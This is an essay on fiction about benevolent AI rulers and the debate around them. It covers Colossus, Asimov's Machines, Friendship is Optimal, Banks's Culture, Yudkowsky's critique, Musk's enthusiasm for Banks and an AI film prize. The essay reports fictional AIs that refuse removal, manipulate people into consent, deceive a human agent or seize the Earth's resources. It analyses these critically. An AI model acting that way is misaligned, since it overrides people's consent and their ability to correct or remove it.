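If Colossus keeps its promises, people born a century later might live much as Asimov's characters do, in peace and plenty under a ruler they can't remove. The main difference is that Colossus kills its opponents, while Asimov's Machines arrange for theirs to be passed over for promotion. But neither Colossus nor the Machines would give up power, even if their opponents persuaded everyone else.

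### A private world for each person

A machine could avoid ruling anyone's neighbours by giving each person a separate world. This would also settle the disputes that Nozick's communities leave unresolved, because nobody would have to live near a slaughterhouse or a strict church.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, a computer bound by Asimov's laws of robotics learns to rewrite physical reality. It cures the sick, abolishes death and lets people have any surroundings they can imagine. Caroline was 106 and dying when it rescued her. Centuries later, she passes the time by having herself killed in elaborate and unpleasant ways. Prime Intellect must not allow a human being to come to harm, so it can't let her die for good and always brings her back. She tracks down its creator, and together they bring the system down and end up alone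 on a wild Earth.

The door in *The Good Place*, which lets people end their afterlife, would have resolved at least part of Caroline's complaint. Prime Intellect's gifts become harmful because she can't decline immortality.

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a *My Little Pony* fan fiction by the pseudonymous Iceman, takes consent more seriously. Celestia, the artificial intelligence that runs an official pony game, aims to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. She offers to copy players' minds into the game, where each will have a world full of companions who suit them perfectly. Her programmers have forbidden her to copy anyone who hasn't agreed, so she works to get people to agree. As more of them leave, the society outside falls apart, and anyone who still refuses has to live in what remains. Eventually she turns the Earth into computing equipment.

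Everyone who moves has agreed to it and is happy. But Celestia is far better at persuasion than they are, and her success with the early customers makes refusing worse for the rest. Readers disagree about whether this is a horror story, and some would apparently choose to move.

Deni Ellis Béchard's novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* begins with every human on Earth waking up alone in a room. An AI tells them it has separated them forever for their own protection, and it creates a new reality for each person based on their desires. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, Béchard says he got the idea from Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips. He thought a machine was more likely to go wrong by following human values too rigidly.

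Béchard argues, roughly, that a machine that drives cars and runs factories will sometimes have to choose who gets hurt. It can avoid the choice only by removing every situation in which anyone could get hurt. Since people are the greatest danger to one another, it has to keep them apart. Béchard was working on this when the COVID-19 lockdown began, which made the logic easier to believe, and he was also spending time in a virtual reality headset.

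When Béchard described the scenario to a friend, the friend asked, "Where do I sign up?" Béchard thinks that for many people the dystopia to fear is the present world, with its hunger and loneliness. That may be true, but the AI in his scenario moves people before they wake, without offering them a choice. Even someone who would have accepted has reason to object to not being asked.

A speech in *The Matrix* (1999) sums up this idea. The machines keep their human captives quiet in a simulation of ordinary life. Agent Smith, a program that polices it, tells the prisoner Morpheus that the first version was a perfect world where nobody suffered. People wouldn't accept it, and great numbers of them died. Some of the machines thought the fault was in the description, because they lacked the language to describe a perfect world. Smith thinks the fault was in the perfect life itself, because human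 beings need misery to believe that anything is real.

Smith is a poor witness because he despises humans, is interrogating one, and has every reason to blame them for the failure. He doesn't consider that even a pleasant life might have something wrong with it if somebody else designed it to keep you docile. Not all the humans in the film prefer reality, either. Cypher betrays his friends so that the machines will put him back in the simulation as somebody rich, with no memory of having left.

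### Habit or sound judgment

These authors may distrust their machines only because stories work better that way. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that dystopia can be fun. Dihal similarly calls Asimov's laws a storytelling device, since there would be no story if they worked perfectly. Writers also copy one another. The Royal Society traces the rebellious creation from *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) to *The Terminator*.

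Habit explains Colossus better than it explains Asimov's Machines. Asimov was tired of robots that turned on their makers, and coined the phrase "Frankenstein complex" for the fear behind them. He set out to write about machines that could be trusted. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines' laws work better than their designers expected, and the Machines become a government nobody can remove.

Political philosophers worried about good rulers long before computers existed. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a perfect despot with "superhuman mental activity" who managed all his people's affairs for them. He thought they would become passive, because people who have no say in their own affairs stop thinking about them. Forster's Vashti and the passengers in *WALL-E* are passive in the way Mill described.

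The philosopher Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if the people stayed lively. He considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it, so he has to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this domination, and thinks a person is unfree if somebody else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On this view, people are unfree under a ruler they cannot dismiss, even a good one.

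The Machines' laws oblige them to act for humanity's good, but this does little to check their power, because the Machines decide what that good is and no one can challenge them in court.

People also have a practical reason to want the power to remove a machine, since its designers may have made a mistake. Sledge meant well, and an order to guard people from harm probably seemed sound when he wrote it. If he had been able to change it after the first complaint about a locked kitchen, Williamson's story would have been about a defect that was found and fixed.

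The best reply comes from Calvin, in the story itself. When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, she tells him it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, wars and economic forces it didn't understand. People today depend on power grids, shipping and financial markets that they could neither run nor do without. They don't vote on the price of wheat, and nobody understands the whole world economy, any more than Forster's characters understand their Machine. If people can live well while depending on all this, it is unclear why they couldn't do so while depending on something kinder and more competent.

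This seems right about dependence but not about rule. The wheat market has no plans for anybody. Power companies and governments have plans, but they need engineers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers to carry them out, and those people can strike, refuse or go elsewhere. Such resistance has stopped many bad rulers. A machine that did all the work itself wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, so people couldn't stop it by withholding theirs.

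The reply is stronger for people who have little control now. Many live under governments that they can't vote out and that don't end hunger in return. For them, Asimov's Machines might well be an improvement, even if Pettit would call it domination.

Surveys suggest that control matters to the public as well, though only indirectly. In a King's College London survey reported by Euronews (2026), four in ten respondents thought AI had more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy, who co-wrote the survey, said people were watching the technology develop "with more fear than excitement", with real concern about jobs. Employers, who would mostly decide how to use it, were more optimistic. Fear of losing a job to a machine is different from fear of being governed by one, and employers may simply expect to make money. But in the earlier British survey by Cave and colleagues, about 62% of respondents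 disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, including one who wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

The distrust therefore seems justified when nobody can remove the machine, but more like habit when an author treats being looked after as sinister in itself. A writer could keep the care and give people an off switch, but they would also need a way to feed themselves after using it. The captain in *WALL-E* can return to Earth, while Asimov's characters might face famine. The writer would also have to explain why a machine as persuasive as Celestia wouldn't talk people out of using the switch. Banks's critics raise a version of this problem when they ask whether his Minds keep humans as pets.

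### Doraemon, Astro Boy and the trouble with East and West

If the political argument is right, stories from other countries should show the same distrust of machines that govern. Many writers think this distrust is peculiar to the West. An article in Philosophy Now says the Terminator reveals Western fears and Astro Boy reveals Japanese aspirations. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a plump robot cat. In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Rees says that China, Japan and South Korea are far more welcoming to intelligent machines, and cites a 2018 survey in which 65% of Chinese people expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities.

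Tezuka Osamu's Astro Boy comics, which began in the early 1950s, are about a powerful and kind robot boy that a scientist built to replace his dead son. Ito's *Before Astroboy* connects the character, whose Japanese name means "mighty atom", to Japan's extreme optimism about science after the war, especially about atomic energy. Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, points out that robots in manga are often colleagues, friends or family members.

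But one friendly robot can't represent a country, let alone a continent. In their collection *Imagining AI* (2023), Cave and Dihal try to replace the contrast between Western fear and Eastern hope with a much wider range of perspectives. Its 25 chapters cover Europe, the Americas and the Pacific, Africa, the Middle East and much of Asia, according to *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI* (Ho and Hoang, 2024). One chapter discusses "The Rooster Prince", a story by the Chinese writer Shuang Chimu whose own three laws of robotics tell robots to observe propriety. Another is about Ranxerox, an android in an Italian comic strip who embodies a youth movement's revolt against middle-class values. Neither example fits neatly on either side of the contrast.

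Two contributors to the collection, the anthropologist Daniel White and the media scholar Hirofumi Katsuno, study people who build emotional robots in Japan. In *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022), they agree that there are real differences. Japanese researchers, for example, considered emotion and the body part of intelligence earlier than most English-speaking researchers did. But White and Katsuno also show how people have constructed the idea that Japanese people have a special affinity with robots. Some Japanese engineers promote *kansei*, roughly "sensibility", as a uniquely Japanese approach to design, but the word entered the field as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German "Sinnlichkeit". Several well-known Japanese robots, including Pepper and the dog Aibo, draw on an American psychologist's theory of emotions.

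This evidence is about engineers, not novelists, so it doesn't settle what Japanese stories are like. However, in Maynard's count, Japanese films were dystopian more often than American films were.

A simpler explanation may be that Astro Boy and Doraemon aren't in charge of anything. They show that Japanese readers are happy to have a robot in the family, and American audiences feel much the same about R2-D2. When Japanese authors put machines in charge, the results are often grim. In *Phoenix: Future*, which Tezuka himself wrote in the late 1960s, computers govern the last underground cities. Two of them disagree, and the resulting war wipes out humanity. In the animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012), a system scans citizens' minds and decides who is dangerous. The heroine learns that the system is monstrous, but leaves it running because the country would collapse without it.

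Doraemon is a robot from the future who lives in a schoolboy's cupboard. He has come to help the boy, Nobita, who is lazy and unlucky, and lends him a gadget in nearly every story. Nobita usually overdoes it, gets into trouble and has to give the gadget up. In one story from the 1970s, Doraemon has to go home and is worried about leaving him. Nobita wants to show Doraemon that he can manage, so when he gets into a fight with the local bully that night, he refuses to call for help and keeps getting up until the bully loses patience and leaves.

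## The Culture novels and their critics

From 1987 until shortly before his death in 2013, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set nine novels and a few shorter stories in or around the Culture, a society where machines are in charge of almost everything. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) quotes a CNN interview in which Banks was asked whether he would like to live there. He answered "Good grief yes" and called it his "secular heaven".

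The Culture is a loose federation of humanoid species and artificial intelligences, with about thirty trillion members across the galaxy. Banks calls its people humans, though they don't come from Earth. He explains in *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay he posted online in 1994, that most of them live on artificial habitats, usually rings about three million kilometres across called Orbitals. There is no money, because machines make whatever people ask for. The computers that run the factories are too simple to be conscious, so the system exploits nobody, and human work has become "something indistinguishable from play, or a hobby".

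There are no laws either, only manners. People who behave badly stop being invited to parties. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for life to make sure they don't kill again. Anyone can call a vote on anything. People live for three and a half to four centuries, mostly in a body like that of someone in their mid-twenties. They can switch off pain, release drugs from glands in their own heads, and change sex over about a year just by wanting to. They can also choose immortality or go into storage until something interesting happens.

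The superintelligent Minds run the ships and most of the Orbitals. Below them are drones, which are independent machines about as clever as people.

Banks also considered how such a society would notice it was going wrong. If one sex had a better time than the other, people would keep changing into it until the imbalance became obvious. If most people chose to spend their days drugged, everyone would know something was wrong with ordinary life. Few utopias include warning signs like these, but neither would reveal a problem if people were sober and equal but privately believed that nobody needed them.

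### A utopia invented for a mercenary

Banks invented the Culture to solve a plot problem and expected to use it only once. In an email interview with Roberts (2014), he said he had a character called Zakalwe, a brilliant soldier, and wanted him to fight for the good guys. He therefore created a society decent enough to be worth fighting for and willing to hire someone like Zakalwe for its dirty work.

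Most of the novels keep this arrangement. They follow agents of Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, or of Special Circumstances, its department for espionage and dirty tricks.

Banks knew it would be hard to get an ordinary Culture citizen into trouble, because everyone carries a terminal, a small device that connects them to the nearest Mind. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* (1988) about people who fell off cliffs and whose terminals relayed their screams in time for a drone to catch them. The Culture's adventure stories therefore tend to begin with somebody losing their terminal, which Banks calls "the equivalent of straying off the path in the wild woods". Some of his characters seek out danger. In *Look to Windward* (2000), people raft down rivers of lava, and some refuse to keep a backup copy of their minds,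 so an accident would kill them permanently.

Banks gives the Minds a sense of humour, which makes them good company and makes them seem like individuals. Ships choose their own names, such as *So Much for Subtlety* and *You'll Clean That Up Before You Leave*. In *Excession* (1996), Minds gossip, sulk and plot against one another by message. One, the *Sleeper Service*, passes the time by arranging its stored passengers in tableaux of famous battles. Jacobs quotes an interview in which Banks was asked whether gods would really be like this and replied, "If we're lucky."

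The Culture avoids imposing a single way of life mainly by letting people leave. When it voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire that was conquering its neighbours, the ships and habitats that lost the vote declared themselves neutral and split off, and many never came back. Individuals can also move to another civilisation, although they lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact supervises their arrival to stop them from setting themselves up as gods on less advanced planets.

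This makes leaving easier than in most of Nozick's communities, but a person who has never been ill or poor gives up a great deal by leaving. In "The State of the Art" (1989), a Culture agent called Linter visits Earth in 1977 and decides to stay. He has his drug glands removed and comes to think Earth's people are more natural because they live as they have to. The ship that brought him disagrees, but can't honestly call him mad, so it does as he asks. He dies in a mugging in New York.

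Whole civilisations can leave the physical universe by Subliming, moving into a realm of pure energy where they live on in a form that nobody left behind understands. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), a people called the Gzilt spend their last weeks before Subliming settling debts and grudges, while the heroine tries to master a very difficult piece of music that few people enjoy. Subliming lets Banks say that greater things are possible without describing them. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture, calls it "a big literary dodge". The Culture could Sublime but hasn't, and Banks told Roberts that it stays to make the physical universe a better place, because Subliming is ultimately selfish.

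### "They also hate to feel useless"

Another reason the Culture stays is that its humans need to feel useful. In his essay, Banks says that people, and the sort of conscious machines that would cooperate with them, "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless". Automation removes the exploitation, but he thinks the Culture's humans would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty, so they need Contact's good works "to let them feel vicariously useful".

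"Vicariously" is an important qualification, because Contact is a small part of the Culture and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Citizens can't even help fund its work, as donors to a lifeboat charity do, because the Culture has no money. Joining Contact brings people closer to the work but doesn't necessarily make them useful. Banks says humans are unnecessary for running a starship and have a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

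He suggests that the Culture can also leave some jobs for people who want them. Factories sometimes need intelligent supervision, and the Culture can adjust the amount to match the number of people who want to do it. These jobs may be absorbing, but the supervisors must know that the factory could manage with fewer of them.

The Minds have less trouble than humans with feeling useless. Their designers gave them a strong desire to experience and understand things, which largely replaces the need to feel useful, and the galaxy is full of things they haven't seen. The Culture has made thousands of changes to human genes. It could presumably have removed the human need to be useful too, and Banks doesn't say why it hasn't. Perhaps he thought that people designed to be content with their position would be too much like the castes in *Brave New World*.

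An appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, shows how much this need matters. The Idirans had no designs on the Culture, which could have moved out of their way. It fought because it would have lost its sense of purpose and its clear conscience if it had stood by, and also to protect the societies the Idirans were conquering. The war killed more than 850 billion people and machines on all sides. Banks evidently thought a contented society would go to war rather than accept that it was no use to anyone.

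### Gurgeh gets a real task

Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, is one of the Culture's best board-game players. He has won nearly everything and is bored. Anyone in the Culture can have anything, so a stake is hard to find. Gurgeh owns a game from a backward planet where people bet on the result, and says, "they make it important. But what do we have to bet with?"

A disgruntled drone called Mawhrin-Skel then offers to help Gurgeh cheat in a game against a talented girl. In the novel, Gurgeh is already winning and is tempted by a perfect victory that nobody in the Culture has ever achieved, though Jacobs says he cheats to avoid losing to her. He doesn't get the perfect victory, and Mawhrin-Skel uses a recording of the cheating to blackmail him.

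Contact has meanwhile asked Gurgeh to visit the Empire of Azad, which chooses its officials and emperor through an immensely complicated game, and the blackmail pushes him into accepting. He spends two years learning the game on the way. The empire is vicious, the danger is real, and he plays better than ever. He reaches the final against the emperor, and the empire falls apart. On the last page, readers learn that Special Circumstances had arranged the whole thing and that the fussy drone Contact sent with him was Mawhrin-Skel in disguise.

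The trip gives Gurgeh what his life at home lacked, a contest that matters and that he can't ask a Mind to win for him. A Mind could have beaten the emperor easily, and a living player is needed only because the empire would never accept a machine as a contestant. The Minds could also have defeated Azad by force, but using Gurgeh was neater and probably killed fewer people.

If life in the Culture really lacks something, we would expect Banks to keep inventing tasks that only a human can do. He does this in *The Player of Games*, but to make it work he has to send his hero, Gurgeh, to another galaxy and have the Minds deceive him. The deception doesn't make Gurgeh's achievement worthless, since the empire does fall. But he might have found the game less thrilling if he had known that the Minds had planned his part in it before he left home.

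Banks had tried a more direct solution in *Consider Phlebas*. Its character Fal 'Ngeestra is one of a few dozen humans whose hunches are so good that the Minds consult them, which gives a few people a job that no machine does better. Banks seems to have dropped the idea in the later novels, perhaps because it was hard to believe. It also would not have given the Culture's trillions of other people anything to do.

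### Ziller asks whether a Mind could write his music

In *Look to Windward*, Mahrai Ziller, a great composer from a species called the Chelgrians, has left home in disgust at his people's caste system and lives on a Culture Orbital. He asks the Orbital's Mind whether it could write a piece that people would take for his. It says it could, and Ziller asks what point there is in his writing anything.

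The avatar first says that Ziller gets the sense of achievement. Ziller tells it to leave his feelings out of it and asks what difference it makes to the listeners. The avatar replies that they would know one of their own kind had written the music. When Ziller supposes that nobody told them, the avatar objects that this would be hiding something from them, and says it has never met a group of humans who didn't care who had written the music.

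The avatar then tells Ziller to think like a mountain climber. Some people struggle for days to reach a summit and find people picnicking there who came by aircraft. Ziller says he would be annoyed. The avatar agrees that it is rude to land while others are still climbing, but points out that the climbers could have flown too, and that they wanted the climb as well as the view.

The comparison works well for climbing, which people do for its own sake. A helicopter doesn't ruin Everest for a climber, because she never supposed that anyone needed her to reach the top. It works less well for a composer who wants to give listeners something they couldn't have got otherwise. Ziller can still give them music by Ziller, which has some value to people who care where a piece came from, but he can no longer tell himself that the world would miss out on a masterpiece if he stopped.

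Citizens of Banks's Culture still care about experiencing things in person. Their simulations are so good that designers have to add cues to remind people that what they're experiencing isn't real, yet people are desperate to attend the premiere of Ziller's new symphony. There aren't enough seats, so they trade favours, inviting people they can't stand to dinner and even agreeing to go camping with them. The Mind is amused to see them reinventing money. Jacobs takes this as a sign that no society can get rid of scarcity. That seems right about concert seats, though this is a rather cheerful kind of scarcity and nobody goes hungry because of it.

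Banks thought art would survive in the Culture, but only as an amateur pursuit. He told Roberts that people there create things because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, because they know that "almost any Mind could do it better". The famous composer in *Look to Windward* and the famous soldier Zakalwe both come from outside the Culture, which is probably deliberate. The Culture seems to bring in people whom necessity or ambition has made exceptional.

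### The extra lion

Yudkowsky makes the best-known case against the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny*, part of the same series on fun as "Eutopia is Scary". He calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science fiction utopias and considers *The Player of Games* a great novel. He complains, among other things, that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences and that its people die after four hundred years without getting any smarter, but his main objection is to the Minds.

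He compares them to Aslan, the lion in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children come to Narnia and help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan does the defeating and could have led the armies without them. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without him. Similarly, he thinks people in the Culture have lost the role of main character in their own history. The argument goes roughly like this:

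1. People with human emotions need others to need them.
2. The Minds don't need them, because a Mind can do anything they do, better and faster.
3. Inventing roles for people so that they will feel useful doesn't satisfy the need, because any Mind could fill those roles in a flash.
4. Good works outside the Culture don't satisfy it either. The Minds could do those better as well, and relieving suffering can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be nobody left to rescue.
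5. So people with human emotions shouldn't have to share a playing field with superintelligences. Either the superintelligences should stay off it, or the people should have different emotions.

Yudkowsky doesn't rule out building a superintelligence, but he wants the first one to have no feelings or experiences, if possible, so that it would be a tool and not another character in the story. Existing people could then become more intelligent at their own pace and decide later whether to create beings like the Minds. He would rather not redesign the people who are already alive.

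This proposal doesn't obviously solve the problem in his second premise. A machine with no inner life could still cure every disease before human researchers did. It would have to hold back deliberately to leave people some things to do, much as Le Guin's City of Mind gives the Kesh information and otherwise leaves them alone. This restraint is easy to defend when the task is writing a symphony, but much harder when a sick child needs a cure.

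A commenter on the essay points out that his plan for people to grow more intelligent also has a weakness. Among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. Once one person does, everyone else is back in the position of the children in Narnia, unless some authority makes the ambitious people wait for the rest.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Another commenter argues that people need the Minds for protection, because some humans have always been willing to wreck a good society to rule it, and a civilisation without something like the Minds would eventually fall to one of them. This is a good reason for people to want the Minds, but it doesn't show that the Minds need people, so it doesn't answer the complaint that people are useless. A guard that stepped in only against tyrants and invaders might provide the same protection without taking over everything else.

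The same commenter thinks economics can show that humans would still be useful, because even if one country makes everything more efficiently than another, both can gain by specialising and trading. Someone else replies with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a human can make one of either. If both already exist, the human should make a widget, since that frees the Mind to make two more gadgets. But if the resources that support the human could support a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, while a Mind and a human could make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Even when the trade makes sense, a person who adds one widget to the Mind's 500 is unlikely to feel indispensable.

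A better reply is that a good life may not need to be useful to anybody. The narrator of *Consider Phlebas* says that the Culture's "sole justification" for its easy life is its good works. Yudkowsky himself objects that either the life is worth living for itself or somebody ought to change it. He seems right. A retired couple who garden, travel and see their friends aren't doing anything wrong, and the Culture's citizens, who live at nobody's expense, don't need to justify their lives either. But people who have nothing to justify can still feel useless, as some retired people do, so this reply answers the narrator better than it answers Yudkowsky's first premise.

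His second premise is easier to challenge, because people need one another as well as machines. Most children in the Culture grow up in large, semi-communal households with many aunts, uncles and cousins. A frightened child who wants her mother doesn't want a Mind instead, even a more competent one, and the same is true of a grieving friend who wants company. Nobody invented these needs to keep humans busy, but they may not be enough for everyone. By convention, each person gives birth to one child, and raising that child takes perhaps twenty years of a life that lasts nearly four hundred.

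### A liberal empire

Jacobs is more worried about what the Culture does to its neighbours. He sees it as liberalism on the largest possible scale, with tolerance and plenty at home and a powerful urge to bring the same benefits to everyone else. He compares its foreign policy to that of George W. Bush, whom Banks detested. He also likens Special Circumstances to the child in the basement in Omelas. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the agent Diziet Sma tells Zakalwe that her department works where the usual rules of right and wrong break down. Zakalwe replies that some people might call that a good excuse for bad behaviour, and she agrees that it may be no more than that.

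The worst example is what happened to Ziller's own people, the Chelgrians. The Culture secretly interfered in their society to weaken the caste system, which set off a civil war that killed billions. The Minds hadn't foreseen it. Jacobs suspects that the Minds are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else. Banks told Roberts that the Culture had got it wrong, and that its horror at the result should make it more careful next time.

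The comparison with Omelas only partly fits. In Le Guin's story, the city's happiness would end if somebody comforted the child, but the Culture would remain rich and healthy if every war in the galaxy stopped, and its agents are usually trying to end those wars. Banks preferred to compare the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking bread to the villagers, although her family, unlike the Culture, may have helped to make them poor.

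Jacobs concludes that "Utopia requires enemies". Part of his evidence is that the novels keep returning to Contact, but that shows only that novels need conflict, as he admits. Banks's essay supports the milder and perhaps sadder conclusion that the Culture needs people to help rather than enemies. It is unlikely to run out of them, since new species keep evolving and getting into trouble, but its citizens are in the awkward position of depending on other people's misfortunes for their sense of purpose.

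### Could the Culture be a dystopia?

Some readers think the Culture is a dystopia whose inhabitants are too comfortable to notice. They point out that its people are oddly alike. Trillions of them live without laws, yet hardly any want to conquer anything or raise an army of clones. This may be partly due to genetic engineering and partly to Marain, the language Minds designed for the Culture to encourage certain ways of thinking. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality changes when he stops speaking Marain.

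Leach concentrates on the imbalance of power between humans and Minds. The Culture treats machines and humans as equals in formal matters such as voting, but the humans depend on the Minds for their safety, while the Minds hardly depend on the humans. She thinks the terminals make citizens childlike, and that the novels show humans becoming redundant as artificial intelligence evolves. Voting doesn't fully correct the imbalance. It works fairly well on Orbitals, but Banks says only that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests.

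The Culture's citizens are probably unfree by Pettit's standard, under which a person is unfree if someone else holds unchecked power over them. They can argue with a Mind, outvote it on some matters and move elsewhere, but they couldn't overthrow the Minds as a group and would have no remedy if the Minds turned on them.

Still, the Culture's humans have more options than pets do. They can join a breakaway faction over a war or persuade a Mind to leave them on another planet. The Minds also consider it a disgrace to read a person's thoughts without permission, and in *Excession* they shun a ship that does it. These customs limit what the Minds do, though they depend on the Minds' willingness to follow them.

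The claim that the Culture is a hidden dystopia is also hard to test against the novels. If happy citizens are evidence of how well the Minds have conditioned them, and unhappy ones like Linter are evidence that the society is flawed, then nothing Banks could have written would count in the Culture's favour. Its people may seem alike only because he had room for a few dozen characters, and he said in his essay that the Culture varied enormously.

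### Elon Musk recommends the Culture

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, name Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman as declared readers of Banks. They argue that his utopia, the Culture, serves to justify social upheaval and authoritarian politics in the present, and that Special Circumstances provides the excuse for breaking the rules. A reader could use the Culture that way, though Zakalwe makes much the same accusation directly to Sma.

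Musk is the most persistent admirer. Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* reports that he called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018 and has named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships. One is a floating landing platform called *Of Course I Still Love You*. In 2024 he told a technology conference that AI would probably bring about Banks's "space socialism", as Language Log's *The future of AI* reports.

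Musk returned to the subject in July 2026, in a long interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. He predicted that within ten years robots and AI would produce such "amazing abundance" that money would become meaningless, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He also said that AI would eventually control almost everything. Gizmodo reports that he suggested everyone read Banks for a vision of the future. Beddoes pointed out that Banks was a socialist, which Musk denied.

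Beddoes was right. Banks told Roberts that the politics of the Culture novels were "generally socialist or communitarian", that he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and that the Culture was "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Musk's reading has some basis, since the novels depict machines that run nearly everything and make money pointless. But in Banks's account, the Culture began when ships and habitats broke away from the states and corporations that controlled them. He admitted he had never worked out the details of its history, so anyone who treats the novels as a forecast has to explain for themselves how such a society would come about.

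Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, say scathingly that Musk takes the Minds and the abundance from Banks but leaves out the abolition of private property. In Musk's picture of this future, as they describe it, work would be voluntary, like gardening. Nobody would have to grow vegetables, but cooking some of your own for your friends would be a nice gesture. This is close to what the avatar tells Ziller, and it depends on the friends caring who grew the vegetables.

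Beddoes told Musk that the Culture didn't seem all that attractive to her, because humans have so little agency compared with the Minds. She could accept the abundance and still not want the life. Banks tried to prevent this reaction by sending Gurgeh to Azad and making room for Ziller's music.

Musk compared humans in the coming world to Labradors and stressed that Labradors are very happy. Banks's joke about passengers, pets and parasites is less flattering, but his Minds have no owners. Musk, by contrast, holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, which now develops AI. Banks told Roberts that to get anything like the Culture, humans would have to develop AIs "and let them be themselves", which he called "another big ask".

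## What hopeful AI stories look like when someone pays for them

Banks invented the Culture to give a mercenary something worth fighting for. He didn't need the offer of a prize, but other writers may need more encouragement. If hopeful stories about AI are scarce mainly because nobody rewards them, paying for them should produce some good ones, and those stories shouldn't all lack the same thing. Several organisations have now offered money for such stories, and a contest worth more than $3.5 million finished in September 2026.

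### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Peter Diamandis started the XPRIZE Foundation in 1996 with a $10 million competition for private spaceflight. In March 2026 he launched one for science fiction films. He grew up watching *Star Trek* and thinks Hollywood has since given young people no future they would want to live in. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his challenge to name "one positive movie about technology". About twenty of the AI films Maynard counted would qualify.

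Under the rules in XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, entrants had to send a three-minute trailer or short film showing a hopeful future made possible by technology, and a written treatment of up to 12 pages. They could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture. According to Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026), they could use AI for anything except the script. The winner would get $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million towards a feature film, which Google and the talent management company Range Media Partners would help to develop.

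Diamandis thought the Future Vision XPRIZE might draw 5,000 or even 10,000 entrants. The organisers received more than 2,500 entries, and the judges announced the winner in Los Angeles on 25 September. Mega (2026), in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*, reports that the judges chose *The Gifted*, an AI-made trailer by an independent filmmaker who goes by Jeff Synthesized. The trailer also won a separate public vote. Four runners-up, *Nobody Dies on Mars*, *Thorne Protocol*, *Senti* and *Slingshot*, received $100,000 each.

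Money did bring out hopeful stories, or at least trailers for them, but cheap software helped. Synthesized directed, edited, scored and mixed his film alone, according to the Albanian news report *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*. A few years ago he could hardly have produced anything like it without a crew. Qazinform's *AAIFF 2026 winners share stories behind their AI-generated films* (2026) reports that a festival of AI-generated films a week later, with a main programme called "The Future Worth Living In", drew 8,067 entries. The festival gave $50,000 to each winner in its special categories, including a comedy about a prank with a dog. Many people are evidently making short films with AI now, and some would probably have made hopeful ones without Diamandis.

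Smaller prizes have drawn more modest visions. In 2024, XPRIZE ran a contest for songs, stories, videos and pictures of life in 2050. XPRIZE (2024) lists Max Calzada Muñoz, who hopes for livable cities with clean air and accessible transport, among the winners. Most people would like to live in such a city, but a competent city council could provide much of this without a superintelligence.

### A mother in the town's network

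*The Gifted* is about an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her voice and her diary. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), his creation spreads through the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community". It only asks questions and never gives orders.

The machine is more than a tool, since it acts without being told to, but the premise depends on its kindness and doesn't require it to be smarter than everyone in town. The trouble in the plot comes from the boy's grief and from the unexpected ways the AI starts to affect the world. The premise also doesn't require the story to explain what people do all day. The mother's replacement could look after a town where everybody still goes to work, and then the story would be about the present with an AI added.

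A machine that only asks can still justify the fear of powerful carers. Celestia, in *Friendship is Optimal*, has to ask, and she still empties the Earth. The people in *The Gifted* may not even get that much say, because the boy builds the AI for himself and it reaches his neighbours through the network. With few changes, the same premise could be a horror story. Synthesized has three minutes to convince viewers that this machine means well, and basing it on somebody's mother is a clever way to do that.

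In *There is nothing like human*, TechRadar's AI editor judged *The Gifted* as a trailer and decided that he didn't want to watch the film. He grants that AI is good at lightning, explosions and collapsing buildings, but thinks a feature would need much better dialogue, and he noticed a lead who looks almost like Amy Adams. His complaints are about the film, and he doesn't say whether he would mind living in the town.

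Some of the other entries give people more to do. Kelley and Inteligencia, in *Future Vision XPRIZE*, describe their three favourites among the fifty films that the organisers selected for public voting:

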